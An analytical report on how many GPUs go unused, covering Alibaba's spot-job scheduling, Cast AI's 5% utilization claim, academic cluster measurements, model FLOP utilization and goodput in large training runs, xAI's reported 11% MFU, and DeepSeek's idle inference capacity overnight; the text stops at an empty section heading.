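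When the task needs its GPUs back, the system signals the spot job to stop and gives it up to 60 seconds to save its work. Evictions take 13 seconds on average, and 95% take 48 seconds or less. The system forces fewer than 5% of jobs to stop. An online service could wait that long before a predictable morning peak, but a department that holds GPUs in case another site fails might not be able to.

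Standby capacity rises at night to as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. If the study counts these hour by hour, as its chart suggests, that is 10,000 GPUs. Spot jobs use 90% of Standby time on average, so only about 1,000 GPUs would be left at the peak. Spot jobs add 25 percentage points to the allocation ratio, or about 39,000 GPUs at the fleet's final size. That is more than Standby's peak, so most spot jobs must run on GPUs that no high-priority job had claimed.

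Spot capacity has not always been dependable. In the older cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, high-priority jobs evicted an average of 49.5% of spot jobs in October 2024. The rate peaked at 93.5% in the late morning and fell to 2.3% in quiet periods. A fixed limit on spot jobs made evictions worse because it allowed too many spot jobs just before demand rose.

Duan and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a forecast. Their system estimates a level that each department's demand is unlikely to exceed over the next few hours, adds up these levels, and offers spot jobs only the remaining GPUs. This limit is cautious because departments seldom all peak together. The system therefore raises it if evictions are rare and spot jobs are waiting a long time, and lowers it if evictions become too frequent. In production, the system reduced the eviction rate by 33.0% and spot jobs' time in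 the queue by 44.1%.

When the scheduler in the newer study has to evict spot jobs, it picks the ones that would lose the least work, measured as a job's number of GPUs multiplied by the time since its last checkpoint. An eight-GPU job that saved its state 15 minutes ago would lose two GPU-hours, while a two-GPU job that saved three hours ago would lose six, so the scheduler would stop the larger job first. It also tries to place new spot jobs on servers with few past evictions. Spot jobs took 24% less time to finish than they did under a version that evicted jobs at random and ignored past evictions.

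An operator could stop spot jobs to make room for an emergency, but that would delay the people who submitted them. The amount of spot work also varies. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Meiyi Li, 2026) uses the Alibaba records to model how much electricity the cluster could save by stopping its spot jobs. The average saving was about 3.5 megawatts, but an operator could be 95% sure of sustaining only 1.95 megawatts for a full day.

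### How many GPUs were really idle?

The study's figures for the number of idle GPUs are inconsistent. In its test of eight kinds of request, 9,000 GPUs make up 28% of the idle ones, which implies a total of about 32,000. Allowing for rounding, the results for all eight kinds fit a total of 30,000 to 33,000. But the 93% allocation ratio implies about 11,000 idle GPUs at most.

Other calculations from the same records support the smaller number as an average. The jobs that Meiyi Li examined used 251.88 million GPU-hours over the last 75 days, or about 140,000 GPUs at a time. Even if the fleet had already reached its final size, that leaves only about 15,500 unassigned. The 140,000 may include some Standby GPUs twice, once for their owner and once for the spot job, but correcting for this would add fewer than 10,000 to the unassigned total. Li also estimates that unassigned GPUs drew 0.69 megawatts,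 enough for about 8,000 GPUs at the model's assumed idle power of very roughly 85 watts each.

*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* puts demand for GPU-hours at 43.4% of supply, which would leave more than half the fleet idle. That figure is probably too low, because many early job records appear to be missing. The paper's total demand for all 185 days is 255 million GPU-hours, barely more than the 252 million that Meiyi Li found in the last 75 days alone.

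The 30,000 GPUs must therefore come from an unusually quiet moment or from a broader definition of "idle". Li and colleagues don't define "idle" for their fragmentation tests, date the tests or reconcile the two numbers. The results for individual GPU types give some evidence about which explanation is right. For each type, the table below shows how many GPUs the 128-GPU jobs in the one-switch test needed when the switch rule didn't apply, alongside an estimate based on the fleet's final size and the average allocation ratio.

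| GPU type | No job at all, on average | In the 128-GPU test | No high-priority job, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| L20 | 600 | 1,800 | 3,900 |
| H20 | 1,300 | 4,100 | 6,000 |
| XPU-A | 3,100 | 11,100 | 17,700 |

For every GPU type, the test found room on more GPUs than were unassigned on average, but on fewer than were free of high-priority jobs. The test may have counted some GPUs running spot jobs, since the scheduler can take those back for a high-priority job. It may also have used records from before departments began adopting the XPU-A in large numbers, around day 120.

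If the test counted GPUs that spot jobs were using, many of the 144 large jobs could have started only by stopping other people's work. An estimate of how many GPUs an outsider could use without displacing anyone should therefore start with the 9,000 to 11,000 unassigned GPUs and subtract those Alibaba needs for repairs and new high-priority jobs.

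## Do companies and universities use only a few percent of their GPUs?

The most quoted utilization figure of 2026 comes from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs. In April, Cast AI (2026) reported that the GPUs in its sample of cloud clusters averaged 5% utilization, compared with 8% for CPUs and 20% for memory. If GPUs everywhere were used this little, nearly all of the world's AI hardware would be idle.

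### Whose GPUs Cast AI measured

The sample consists of clusters on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud that run Kubernetes, a program that places applications on a group of servers and restarts them if they fail. *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (Knowles, 2026) puts the number of clusters at 23,000. Cast AI recorded CPU and memory use throughout 2025 and GPU use until April 2026, before the organizations turned on its main product, automation. They were therefore either prospective customers or customers who had not yet started using it. Companies that already run their machines efficiently have less reason to contact Cast AI, so the sample probably leans toward wasteful ones.

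Cast AI sells autonomous optimization as a remedy for low GPU use, and in the report's press release its president, Laurent Gil, calls it "the only rational response" to the economics of cloud hardware. This commercial interest is a reason to check which readings went into the average, but not to doubt the readings themselves, because the company measured clusters directly instead of surveying their owners.

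The 23,000 clusters include some without GPUs, and the press release gives no separate count of those with GPUs, which could be far fewer. According to Cast AI's *GPU utilization* documentation, GPU readings exist only where an additional monitoring program is running, and organizations had to ask for access to the feature. Cast AI's *GPU Cost Monitoring* breaks the average down into 2% on Azure, 5% on AWS and 6% on Google Cloud, but the company does not consider these differences statistically significant. A threefold gap across thousands of GPU clusters normally would be significant, so either few clusters had GPUs or their utilization varied greatly.

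### What the 5% averages

The monitoring program reads several counters on Nvidia's chips. Cast AI's *GPU metrics exporter* documentation lists SM activity and "graphics engine activity", the share of time that any part of the chip's processing engine is working. The company's cost-monitoring guide uses a third counter, the one that nvidia-smi displays. A chatbot that keeps a tenth of the SMs busy for half the day would score 5% on SM activity and about 50% on the other two. Cast AI's documentation doesn't specify which counter the reported 5% comes from, so the GPUs may have been working for much more than 5% of the time.

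The report also uses "utilization" in another sense. According to the report, sharing GPUs between programs raised one cluster's utilization from about 100% to between 200% and 300%. A chip can't be active more than 100% of the time, so this figure must be the number of GPUs that programs requested as a percentage of the number the cluster physically had.

Cast AI describes the 5% as an average across clusters, which suggests that a cluster with four GPUs counts as much as one with hundreds. Suppose nine clusters have four GPUs each and use 2% of their capacity, while a tenth has 136 GPUs and uses 49%. Average utilization is then 6.7% across clusters but 39% across all the GPUs. In a 2023 Cast AI sample, larger clusters did use more of their CPU capacity, averaging 17% for clusters with at least 1,000 CPUs and 13% for those with at least 50. If GPUs follow the same pattern, an unweighted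 average across clusters understates average GPU utilization.

The 136-GPU cluster in this example is real. It sustained 49% utilization on Nvidia H200s, the best result in the report, and one organization reached 30% on the older H100s. *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) attributes the gap between 5% and 49% almost entirely to technique. The kind of work may matter just as much, since a company with steady demand can keep its GPUs busy more easily than one whose demand peaks at certain hours. Cast AI states that it collected all its utilization data before its automation was on. If so, the cluster reached 49% without Cast AI's product.

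Even a well-run company would not get close to 100%. Gil told VentureBeat that about 30% is a reasonable target for a fleet that people manage by hand, allowing for nights and weekends. A service that is busy ten hours a day, Monday to Friday, is busy for about 30% of the week.

### Why the figure doesn't apply to AI developers

Press accounts applied the figure beyond the sample. The headline of TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* refers to millions of mostly idle GPUs. Cast AI's phrase was "millions of compute resources", which included CPUs, memory, network and storage as well as GPUs. *5% GPU utilization*, a follow-up article, cited the figure alongside an estimate that AI infrastructure would add $401 billion of new spending in 2026, although much of that money buys hardware for companies outside the sample.

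TechRadar's opinion article *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* went further. It began with OpenAI's finances, then used Cast AI's figure to argue that the GPUs "these companies" hoard are mostly unused. Its author works for io.net, a marketplace for idle GPUs.

Cast AI's figure can't support that argument because its sample leaves out a large part of the world's supply. VentureBeat's *FOMO is why enterprises pay for GPUs they don't use* notes that the 5% excludes AI laboratories running dedicated training. The sample also leaves out the machines cloud companies use for their own products, GPUs at specialist providers such as CoreWeave, and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for 20% to 30% at the end of 2025. The two shares may overlap,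 because AI developers rent some of their chips from Google.

The limited evidence on training suggests much higher use. Uptime Institute estimates that the average GPU server used for training is in operation 80% of the time, though its chips run well below their peak speed.

### What independent studies measured

Sheinberg and colleagues found that the Princeton cluster averaged 29% SM utilization over ten days, but that half of its 7,399 jobs averaged below 5%, which is similar to Cast AI's figure. The second figure is lower because it counts every job equally, however long it ran. About a quarter of the jobs lasted less than ten minutes, while another quarter ran for more than eight hours and must have used most of the GPU time. Among single-GPU jobs, a third of those that ran for more than eight hours averaged above 50% SM utilization, compared with a tenth overall.

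Jobs that never use their GPUs show the same effect. At Princeton, they were about 18% of jobs but less than 3% of reserved GPU time, and most of them ended within a minute. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer with 6,144 A100s. In July 2024, 14% of the 118,276 jobs examined never used a GPU, but they took only 3% of the machine time.

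Sencan and colleagues also report an average utilization of 72%, which they calculated by averaging each job's highest reading. A job that ran at 100% for one minute and then sat idle all day would count as 100%, so the figure only seems to contradict those from Princeton and Cast AI.

The most detailed recent measurements come from a large academic AI cluster. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, took readings from 756 GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. They focused on jobs lasting at least two hours, which used 91% of the energy that went to jobs, and sorted each second into one of three states:

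- active, with a program loaded and some sign of work (61% of job time)
- execution-idle, with a program loaded but almost nothing happening (15%)
- deep idle, with a job assigned but no program loaded on the GPU (24%)

A GPU counts as execution-idle if its processing and memory activity stay below 5%, and its data traffic below 1 gigabyte per second, for at least five seconds. A single reading above any of these limits makes it count as active. The 61% therefore doesn't measure how hard the GPUs worked, and they could have spent much of that time at 10% SM utilization.

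| Source | What the figure averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cast AI | GPU utilization across cloud clusters | 5% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | SM utilization of the median job | Below 5% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | SM utilization of the whole cluster over ten days | 29% |
| Lei and colleagues | Share of long jobs' time with the GPU active | 61% |
| Sencan and colleagues | Each job's highest GPU utilization | 72% |

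The 29% figure is the best of these for judging how much of a cluster's processing capacity goes unused, because it covers every GPU for the whole period. But it comes from a single university in 2024, where chemistry and chemical engineering reserved 61% of the GPU time and computer science 5%, so an AI company's cluster would be used differently.

Sheinberg and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found underused GPUs on shared clusters. One, from 2019, covered Philly, a Microsoft cluster for deep learning. The other, from 2021, covered a group of clusters called Helios and also found long queues. Both studies used the nvidia-smi type of counter, so the share of SMs at work was probably lower than the utilization they reported.

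Whether anyone else could use the idle time depends on why the GPU is idle.

### Forgotten sessions

Nvidia lists several causes of idle GPUs in its own research clusters: sessions that researchers left open, stalled jobs, data-processing jobs that needed only CPUs, and jobs that reserved every GPU in a server but used only a few. Its engineers built a program that ends jobs whose GPUs have done nothing for an hour, and they let users adjust the time limit for work with long quiet phases. This program and other fixes cut the waste from about 5.5% to about 1%.

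Nvidia's 5.5% is the share wasted, whereas Cast AI's 5% is the share used. Nvidia's one-hour rule explains part of the contrast. In the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, 99% of execution-idle periods lasted less than 14 minutes, so the rule would not have counted them. Nvidia's engineers also saw jobs that used their GPUs inefficiently more often than jobs that left them completely idle.

An outsider could use a forgotten GPU with little harm to its owner. If the operator wants to keep the session alive, the outsider's work has to fit in the memory the session leaves free. Nvidia instead ends the job, which frees the GPU for other researchers who may already be waiting in the queue. The idle capacity is also small. At Princeton, completely idle jobs held the equivalent of at most nine of the 319 GPUs.

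### Jobs that wait for data

Many AI jobs alternate between CPU and GPU work. VentureBeat cites an analysis by the software company Anyscale, in which a job loads and prepares its data on CPUs, trains or runs a model on GPUs, and then returns to the CPUs. If these stages run as one package, the job holds its GPU even while it is using only CPUs. Some of the deep-idle time in Lei and colleagues' cluster has a similar cause. For example, a job may hold a GPU while it downloads a large model that it needs before it can start.

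GPUs also go idle after the program has loaded. Lei and colleagues examined the seconds before each execution-idle period. In 48% of cases there was heavy traffic between the GPU and the rest of its server, and in 17% there was heavy network traffic, which suggests the program was waiting for data. In another 33% the GPU had been computing and then stopped. Training jobs and batch inference spent 12% to 13% of their running time in these idle periods.

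During the initial setup, a borrower could use the whole GPU, including its memory, but would have to give it up as soon as the owner's program was ready. The later gaps are much harder to use because half of them last nine seconds or less, so a borrower's program would already have to be in the GPU's memory. Princeton had room for this, since more than 70% of its jobs used less than a fifth of their GPU's memory. But if the borrower's work overran the gap, it could delay the owner's whole job.

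A company could instead prepare its data on ordinary CPU servers and request a GPU only when the data is ready. That frees a whole GPU for someone else, but the company no longer holds it.

### Models with no requests to answer

Execution-idle time was highest for online services, whose models stay loaded between requests. In the academic cluster, GPUs running these services were execution-idle for 61% of the time that a program was loaded. To test whether commercial services would behave similarly, Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft Azure on their own GPUs. Low-activity gaps of any length took up 14% to 76% of the time. The figure was highest for a coding service, whose short requests left the GPU waiting again within seconds.

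These gaps probably account for part of Cast AI's low average, as they do for Alibaba's 6% median in online inference. Cast AI found that customers typically size the fleet for peak demand and almost never share GPUs between models.

Sharing can work when the models are small and requests are infrequent. Cast AI reports that ALLEN Digital, an education company, cut its costs by 30% to 40% without slowing responses by putting seven models on shared GPUs. Busier services are harder to consolidate without slowing responses. Lei and colleagues moved most of one service's requests onto four of its eight GPUs and slowed the other four down to save energy. The time within which 95% of requests were answered rose by 80%.

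An outsider could therefore use some of this time, but only with a program that fits in memory beside the model and pauses whenever a request arrives. Few large jobs can work that way. At night, a service could unload some copies of its model and lend out whole GPUs until morning.

### GPUs kept for fear of losing them

Some companies hold more GPUs than they need because they doubt they could get them back after giving them up. As Gil described it to VentureBeat, a company asks a cloud provider for 48 GPUs and waits for weeks or months. The provider then offers 36 if the company commits to one or three years, and mentions five other customers who would take them. The company signs before it knows how many it will use. Some customers keep paying hourly rates, which Gil puts at about three times the price of a one-year reservation, because giving up the machines seems riskier.

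In TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*, Debo Ray, who founded the cloud software company DevZero, gave the example of clusters with 96 GPUs that ran at 23% utilization, with 31 copies of an application idle for 22 hours a day. If each copy held one GPU, that idle time would equal about 28 GPUs, or 30% of the cluster, which would explain only part of the unused 77%. Ray thinks it is rational to hold on to GPUs when they are hard to replace.

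Both accounts come from people who sell ways to reduce the waste, and neither measures how much of it is due to hoarding. That share matters to an outside borrower, because a GPU that a company keeps purely as insurance may have no program on it, so the borrower could use the whole chip, perhaps for weeks. The owner mainly wants to be sure of getting the GPU back, so a loan that guarantees its return could suit both sides, much as Alibaba's Standby system does for Alibaba's departments.

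An owner that shared its GPUs with another company would also have to trust that company's programs on its servers, or have the cloud provider isolate the machine first. Its own staff may want the GPUs too. Ray has met teams that were waiting for GPUs while their company's clusters had idle ones they didn't know about.

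## How much of a chip's arithmetic does a training run use?

A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators working day and night for weeks, while a company's chatbot may sit idle during quiet hours. But the chips usually do less than half the arithmetic they could at their peak rate. Developers report this share as model FLOP utilization (MFU). In 2026, news outlets reported an MFU of 11% at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and some writers took this to mean that most of its GPUs were idle.

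### Calculating MFU

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it multiplies by almost every one of its parameters and adds up the results, so running the model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, this brings the total to six FLOPs per parameter per token. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token,

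MFU ≈ (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (chips × peak FLOPs per second per chip)

The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, is dense and has 405 billion parameters, so training on each token took about 2.4 trillion FLOPs. If the cluster processed 2.7 million tokens a second, each GPU would do about 400 trillion FLOPs a second. The H100's peak is 989 trillion, so the MFU would be 40%. Meta's published figures, which *MLSYSIM* (2026) cites, ranged from 38% to 43%.

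The factor of six leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares tokens with one another. Attention takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), it adds 29% to the count for a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time. Not all developers include attention in their counts.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the parameters active for each token, because the model sends each token to only a few of its many groups of parameters, called experts. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters but activates 23.4 billion per token. Its developers report an MFU of 21%. Counting all the parameters would raise that to an impossible 450%.

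Mistakes in calculating model FLOPs utilization (MFU) can be hard to spot. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts job at Nvidia with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best results in the company's fleet. The model compressed its data to a quarter of the width before passing it to the experts, but the software calculated the arithmetic as if the experts had worked at full width. The corrected MFU was 18%.

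MFU also depends on which peak rate is used. An H100 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, with an 8-bit peak of 1,978 teraFLOP/s. Dividing Llama 3's 400 teraFLOP/s by that peak instead of the 16-bit one halves its MFU to 20%, although the training speed is the same. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* does the opposite and divides the speed of 4-bit training by the 16-bit peak, which inflates MFU and can push it above 100%.

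In a run on 6,144 GB200s, a newer GPU model, Nvidia's engineers normally used a mix of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but sometimes switched to 16-bit alone to find faults. The GPUs did about as much arithmetic per second either way, but the reported MFU rose after each switch to 16-bit because the GPUs' peak speed is lower in 16-bit arithmetic.

### What developers report

The table below gives MFU against each chip's 16-bit peak. The last column multiplies MFU by that peak to show how much arithmetic each chip did for the model. *MLSYSIM* supplies the utilization figures for Meta's Llama 3 and for PaLM, a dense Google model.

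| Run | Chips | Peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | MFU | Achieved per chip (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 275 | 46% | 127 |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 989 | 38–43% | 376–425 |
| 608 Nvidia research jobs, 2025 | 8 to 5,888 H100 per job | 989 | 25% | 248 |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 |

Beam's MFU is less than half of PaLM's, but each chip training Beam did nearly four times as much arithmetic. A developer that moves to faster chips can therefore get more arithmetic from each one even if MFU falls. Wongpanich and colleagues found that programs on a new type of TPU often start far below the chip's peak speed and get closer to it as engineers adapt the software. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run efficiently, because tokens have to travel between the chips that hold different experts.

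ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reported an even higher MFU of 55.2% in *MegaScale* (2024) for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12,288 GPUs. That was 1.34 times the MFU of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software.

Developers tend to publish their best runs, so Nvidia's 608 jobs probably give a better idea of everyday training. They came from 26 users of one research group over two weeks. Weighting the jobs by their number of GPUs lowers the average MFU from 25% to about 23%. The 8-GPU jobs averaged 29%, the 1,024-GPU jobs 35% and the 5,888-GPU jobs 14%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. In a separate review of several large internal clusters, Nvidia found an average of about 20%, below the 35% to 50% it considers healthy. Only a fifth of the workloads in that fleet had a reported MFU.

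### Where the rest goes

No program can reach a chip's full peak. The peak on the H100's data sheet is based on its tensor cores running at 1,830 megahertz. When Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 do nothing but multiply large matrices, its clock averaged 1,352 megahertz, because the chip slows down to limit its power use and temperature. At that speed it can reach at most 74% of its peak. The 40% of peak that Llama 3's training reached was therefore more than half of what an H100 could sustain in this test.

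A chip also waits for data from its own memory. Large matrix multiplications use each number many times after reading it, but other steps do little arithmetic per number read. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that during those steps the GPU utilization counter may stay high while MFU drops. Models that recommend products or videos are an extreme case because they spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43% for one such model trained on six GPUs.

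Chips lose more time communicating with each other, unless the software lets them compute during the exchange. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the loss at 10% to 15% for one common method on 64 GPUs. Beam's engineers found that one routine used so many of each GPU's processing units that the communication program couldn't run at the same time. Replacing the routine shortened each training step by 10%. Wongpanich and colleagues report that at Google, better overlap between communication and computation made training up to 1.38 times as fast and brought a 500-billion-parameter model to 72% of peak on 1,024 TPUs.

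Developers often split a large model into stages on different GPUs and pass the data from one stage to the next. The later stages have nothing to do at the start of each step, and the earlier ones run out of work before the end. With four stages and 12 small batches of data, each GPU works for 12 of 15 time slots and sits idle for the other three, a loss of 20%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) calls these gaps a major efficiency concern in training. Using more batches per step reduces the share of time lost, but a developer can't always add them without changing how the model learns.

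A faulty part or a routine software task can slow one chip and hold up the rest of the job. Beam's training software periodically clears unused data from memory. If each process did this at a different time, the others would keep having to wait, so the engineers made all of them do it together every 50 steps.

Some losses come from simple mistakes. A robotics team at Nvidia left a debugging option on in a job with 256 H100s, which made the GPUs wait for slow checks on ordinary processors. With the option off, the GPUs used 2.5 times as much of their peak arithmetic capacity.

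MFU can also leave out arithmetic that the chips do. To save memory, some runs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the formula doesn't count the repeated work. When Beam's developers moved on to training with much longer texts, MFU fell to 13.7% for texts of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% for about 512,000. Their formula omits attention, which was about 2% of the arithmetic in the main run but probably a much larger share for long texts, so the omission likely explains part of the drop.

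### Why generating text has a low MFU

A model generates text one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory for each one. Suppose a chip can do 300 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte, and each parameter is two bytes. The chip could then do 600 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one parameter. If it is serving only one user, it does just two FLOPs with each parameter it reads, so its MFU is about 0.3% even though it is running constantly.

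Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, it would do 200 of the possible 600 FLOPs, or 33%. Real systems do worse because the chip also has to read stored data about each user's conversation. Reading a user's prompt is more efficient, since the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once.

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) measured model FLOPs utilization (MFU) for PaLM running on 64 TPU v4 chips. With 256 requests at a time, MFU was 47% for reading prompts and 30% for generating answers.

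Developers now also generate a lot of text during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and then learns from the results. Reflection trained Beam this way on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. For every GPU updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running it to produce attempts, so roughly 80% to 84% of the GPUs were doing inference. If a developer shifts its fleet toward reinforcement learning, its average MFU may fall even if each kind of work is as efficient as before.

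### Time lost to failures

A developer can also lose training time in ways that MFU doesn't show, because MFU usually describes only the steps that a run completed. Multiplying MFU by goodput gives the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into the finished model.

Beam's MFU was 21% at full speed but averaged 18% because the job ran slowly after each restart. Goodput was 77%, so about 14% of the peak arithmetic over the 21.9 days contributed to the model. Calculating from the totals gives a similar result, as Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens needed about 13% of the arithmetic its GPUs could have done at peak in that time.

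The run restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to complete a first step and another 50 minutes to reach 95% of full speed, and 19 attempts crashed again before the job fully recovered. Towards the end, the engineers stopped the run to install fixes they had collected, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. The company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days of the lost time. Excluding those days, goodput would have been about 83%.

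Larger companies report higher goodput, but they don't all define it the same way. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data center. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that figure is the share of time the TPUs spent computing. About 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or work that engineers later rolled back, so the share of time that produced lasting progress was closer to 89%.

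Hardware failed several times an hour during that run. Google's software kept training on the remaining TPUs, at about 97% of full speed, until the failed group recovered. Each failure delayed training by tens of seconds, rather than the ten minutes or more it would have taken to wait for replacements. *Gemini* (2023) reports that engineers raised the first Gemini model's goodput from 85% to 97% by keeping extra copies of the model's state in memory, so the job could recover without reloading a checkpoint from storage.

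ByteDance reports up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to ByteRobust, a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines instead of searching for the faulty one. Each removal takes out several healthy machines too, but the thousands of other GPUs can resume sooner.

Engineers cause some of the interruptions themselves. Deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months. These restarts lower goodput slightly but can raise MFU, because engineers can use them to install faster software. Over two long runs, ByteDance's engineers raised MFU by a factor of 1.25 for a dense model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model.

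Wongpanich and colleagues apply their three-ratio formula to Google's whole internal TPU fleet but withhold the combined result for commercial reasons. They report that the first ratio, the share of time in which jobs have all the chips they need, is above 95% for jobs of every size. If that share is relative to the fleet's full capacity, as their definition suggests, TPUs are free or waiting for the rest of their job's chips less than 5% of the time.

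Recovering quickly from failures requires spare chips. Beam's run used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack, and the other eight ran low-priority work until the main job needed them. Ironwood, Google's newest system in the 2026 paper, can keep 16 blocks of TPUs in reserve for every 128 in use. In both cases the reserve is 11% of the total, and it counts as headroom even when other jobs are using it.

### The xAI memo

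Business Insider first reported the 11% figure, which comes from an internal xAI memo. In The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, Palazzolo cites a person who saw the data and puts xAI's fleet at around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival company told her that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%, but that 11% was "appallingly low".

Some accounts treated this figure as the share of chips in use. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* equates it with about 60,000 GPUs. Planet Earth and Beyond's *xAI Is Dying* concludes that xAI's data center was mostly idle because so few people used its chatbot, Grok.

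The memo's figure is MFU, so it doesn't support either claim. An MFU of 11% means that the GPUs together did as much arithmetic for xAI's models as 55,000 GPUs would do at their peak rate, which no GPU can sustain. All 500,000 could have been running. During the Llama 3 run, nearly all of Meta's GPUs were working together on a single job, but reading MFU as the share of GPUs in use would imply that 60% of them were idle.

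It is unclear from the reporting which GPUs the average covered, whether it included time between jobs, and which peak rate xAI used. If it covered only active training jobs, the GPUs were running jobs far below their peak rate. If it covered the whole fleet at all hours, some GPUs were probably idle. For example, the fleet would average 11% if 55% of its GPUs were in use at a time, running jobs at the 20% average of Nvidia's clusters. If xAI used the 8-bit peak, its MFU would be 22% by the 16-bit standard.

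Some evidence points to both idle and slow chips. The Information explains that training can come in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes technical problems in training across three sites. These included delays between the sites and a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips that left the faster chips waiting for the slower ones.

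Mixed hardware can lower MFU a lot without leaving any chip unassigned. An H100 at 40% MFU does about 400 teraFLOP/s. If a GB200 has to keep the same pace, its MFU is 16%, because its peak is 2,500 teraFLOP/s. xAI has not published a breakdown showing how much of its low MFU came from mixed hardware.

At 40% MFU, xAI could have done the same work with about 137,500 GPUs, or 28% of its fleet, leaving more than 360,000 free. That would have required its programs to run 3.6 times as fast on each chip, and the smaller group of GPUs to have enough memory for the same jobs. According to Mujtaba, xAI was aiming for 50% MFU. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, also leased xAI's Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic.

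### Could someone else use the unused arithmetic?

Other jobs can rarely use a chip's spare arithmetic capacity while a training job is running, because large models take up most of the memory on each chip and many of the idle periods last only a fraction of a second.

Some small jobs leave more of the chip free. The recommendation model in *EvoSkillRec* used about 8 of each GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory and very little of its arithmetic capacity, so another small program could run beside it. The two might still slow each other down if both needed the same data connections.

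Engineering work that raises MFU can free whole GPUs. After the robotics team at Nvidia removed its debugging option, it could in principle have trained at the old speed on about 100 of its 256 GPUs. A team in that position would normally keep all its GPUs and finish sooner. In an emergency, it could keep to its original schedule and lend out the GPUs it no longer needed without delaying anyone's work.

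Most fixes take longer than changing one setting. ByteDance's improvements would free 20% to 37% of the GPUs if training ran at its original speed, but its engineers made them over months of training. Someone who needs computing this week can't count on that capacity, and by the time it is available, the developer may already have planned to use it for a larger model.

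## How much inference capacity is free outside peak hours?

People use AI models more during the working day than at four in the morning, and a company that serves them needs enough chips for its busiest hour. At night it may have whole machines left over, which are much easier to lend than the arithmetic that a training run leaves unused. The number of idle machines depends on the ratio of peak to average demand. If a company holds exactly enough chips for its peak and its ratio is R,

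idle share = 1 − average / peak = 1 − 1 / R

A ratio of 1.25 leaves 20% of the chips idle on average, and a ratio of 2 leaves half. The formula assumes that the number of chips needed rises in proportion to demand.

### DeepSeek's day

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in early 2025. Its V3 and R1 models together occupied 278 machines at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs in each machine. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures and gives the period as noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, Beijing time. Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language news site, gives the same figures but has the period running from midnight to midnight.

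DeepSeek used 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average, a ratio of 1.23. The difference is 410 GPUs, or 18.4% of the peak number. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives DeepSeek's daily cost as $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which confirms the average because 1,814 GPUs would cost exactly that much for 24 hours.

Over the day, the 410 GPUs add up to 9,840 GPU-hours. If all of that time fell within the same eight hours, 1,230 GPUs would have been free of inference work. But DeepSeek runs fewer inference machines at night and uses the others for research and training, so an outsider who took them would have delayed DeepSeek's own researchers.

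The figures count the machines assigned to inference but don't show how busy each one was. If some of the machines still serving users at night were lightly loaded, DeepSeek could have freed more than 18%. The figures also cover only one Thursday and Friday, so they don't show weekend use.

### How much demand rises and falls

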